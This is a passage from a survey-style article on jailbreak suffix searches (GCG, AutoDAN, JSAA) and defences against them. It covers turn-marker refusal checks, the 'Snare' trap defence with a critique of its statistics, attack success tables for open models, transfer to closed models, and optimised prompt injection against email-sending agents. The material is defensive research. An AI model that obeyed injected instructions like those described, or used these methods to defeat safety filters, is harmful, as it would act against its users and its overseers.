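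At intervals during a reply, Zhang and colleagues insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn, which avoids the need to train for every possible opening. Models learn to refuse right after this marker, and repeating it seems to make them reconsider what they have written. One version lets the model write a few tokens after the marker and stops the reply if they contain a refusal. This made Claude Sonnet 4 refuse more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. The other version applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the marker. It reduced the average success rate of GCG and other prompt attacks from over 50% to below 3%, with few false alarms on harmless tasks.

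Both versions act during text generation, so someone running an open model could leave them out. The tests cover long harmful openings, attack prompts and further training of the model. Searching for attacks that also fool the classifier would be a harder test.

### Setting traps for the search

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, target the suffix search. They choose 100 traps, pieces of text that rarely occur in ordinary writing, and fine-tune the model so that searching for a low loss leads towards them. The search may then get stuck on a suffix that doesn't work. If it finds one that works, the suffix will often contain a trap, which the defender can recognise.

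The method also exploits attackers who judge success only by checking for refusal phrases. When a trap is present, the training encourages the model to give a harmless reply that doesn't sound like a refusal. An attacker who takes this for success stops searching too early. In tests with AutoDAN, all the replies that the attacker would have counted as successes were harmless on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 96% were harmless on Vicuna-13B.

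Du and colleagues report that the average success rate fell from 53% to 1% across five attacks and three models. But they count an attack as a failure even when it gets a harmful answer, if they can trace its suffix. They traced the suffixes behind 109 of the 124 harmful answers. There were 1,500 attempts in total (five attacks on three models, with 100 requests each), so the models seem to have given a harmful answer about 8% of the time. That is still far below 53%, but tracing a suffix prevents a harmful answer only if the system checks the prompt and blocks it before the model responds.

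The 87.9% tracing rate depends heavily on one attack, which accounts for 91 of the 109 traced suffixes. *Snare* traced only 18 of the 33 suffixes from the other four attacks, including 4 of 9 from GCG. A prompt counts as traceable if it contains any trap. Du and colleagues' rule for setting this threshold guarantees only that at least 80% of ordinary prompts contain no traps, so false alarms could be common unless traps are much rarer than the rule requires.

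With the defence in place, GCG never succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B, even when the attacker knew and avoided every trap or searched for up to 4,000 steps. But the test of trap-avoiding attackers used only 25 requests, and an attack with a true success rate of 11% would fail on all 25 about one time in 20. GCG was also one of the weaker attacks on this model. Without the defence, it succeeded on 28% of requests, while a random search called JSAA succeeded on 94%. JSAA would have been a better choice for this test.

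*Snare* adds almost no delay and needs about 16 megabytes of extra memory. Some separate safety models, which read the prompt or the reply, blocked about as many attacks but needed roughly a thousand times as much memory. The effect on ordinary performance was mixed. Vicuna's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.6% to 50.4%, while Llama-3's score on a reasoning test rose from 70.0% to 76.2%. Du and colleagues designed the method only for attacks that search for a suffix step by step, so it isn't meant to stop persuasive prompts written by hand.

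### How newer models fare

Many of the best-known suffix results come from Llama-2 and Vicuna and are now mainly of historical interest. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of requests without any attack.

Some later open models resist GCG better but remain vulnerable to other searches. Du and colleagues measured these success rates on 100 requests without their defence, in per cent:

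| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28 | 7 | 71 |
| GCG variant with fewer constraints | 89 | 38 | 81 |
| JSAA | 94 | 85 | 77 |

With JSAA, Llama-3 was slightly easier to attack than Vicuna, but it would have seemed about ten times as safe as Vicuna to a tester who used only GCG.

Even training a model to resist attacks doesn't reliably protect it if its weights are public. *Claudini* also tested Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The attacker wanted it to write "Hacked" instead of doing what the user had asked. The best existing method succeeded on 82% of 50 instructions, and the best methods designed by agents succeeded on all of them. Because writing "Hacked" was the attacker's whole goal, the result shows how strong the searches have become but doesn't measure how often a model that agrees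 to a harmful request goes on to answer it.

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can try suffixes found on another model, but success rates vary widely. Du and colleagues found that suffixes from an undefended Llama-3-8B worked on 20% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11% of requests to GPT-4.1 Mini. In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, strings found on other models worked on at most 5% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, but on 52% to 73% of requests to Vicuna.

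*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) studied agents, models that can take actions such as sending emails. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read and surrounds it with optimised text. The search target is a sentence in which the agent says it will carry out the instruction. This target worked better than the exact command. It includes the attacker's task, just as a request-repeating target includes the user's request.

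Hofer and colleagues judged an attack by what the agent did, such as sending the email, so a mere promise to send it would not count as a success. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, while a method that uses another language model to write and revise the hidden instructions succeeded 45.2% of the time. Attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, but the method using a language model succeeded about 5% of the time when aimed at GPT-5 directly. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these results may not hold for the models that have replaced it.
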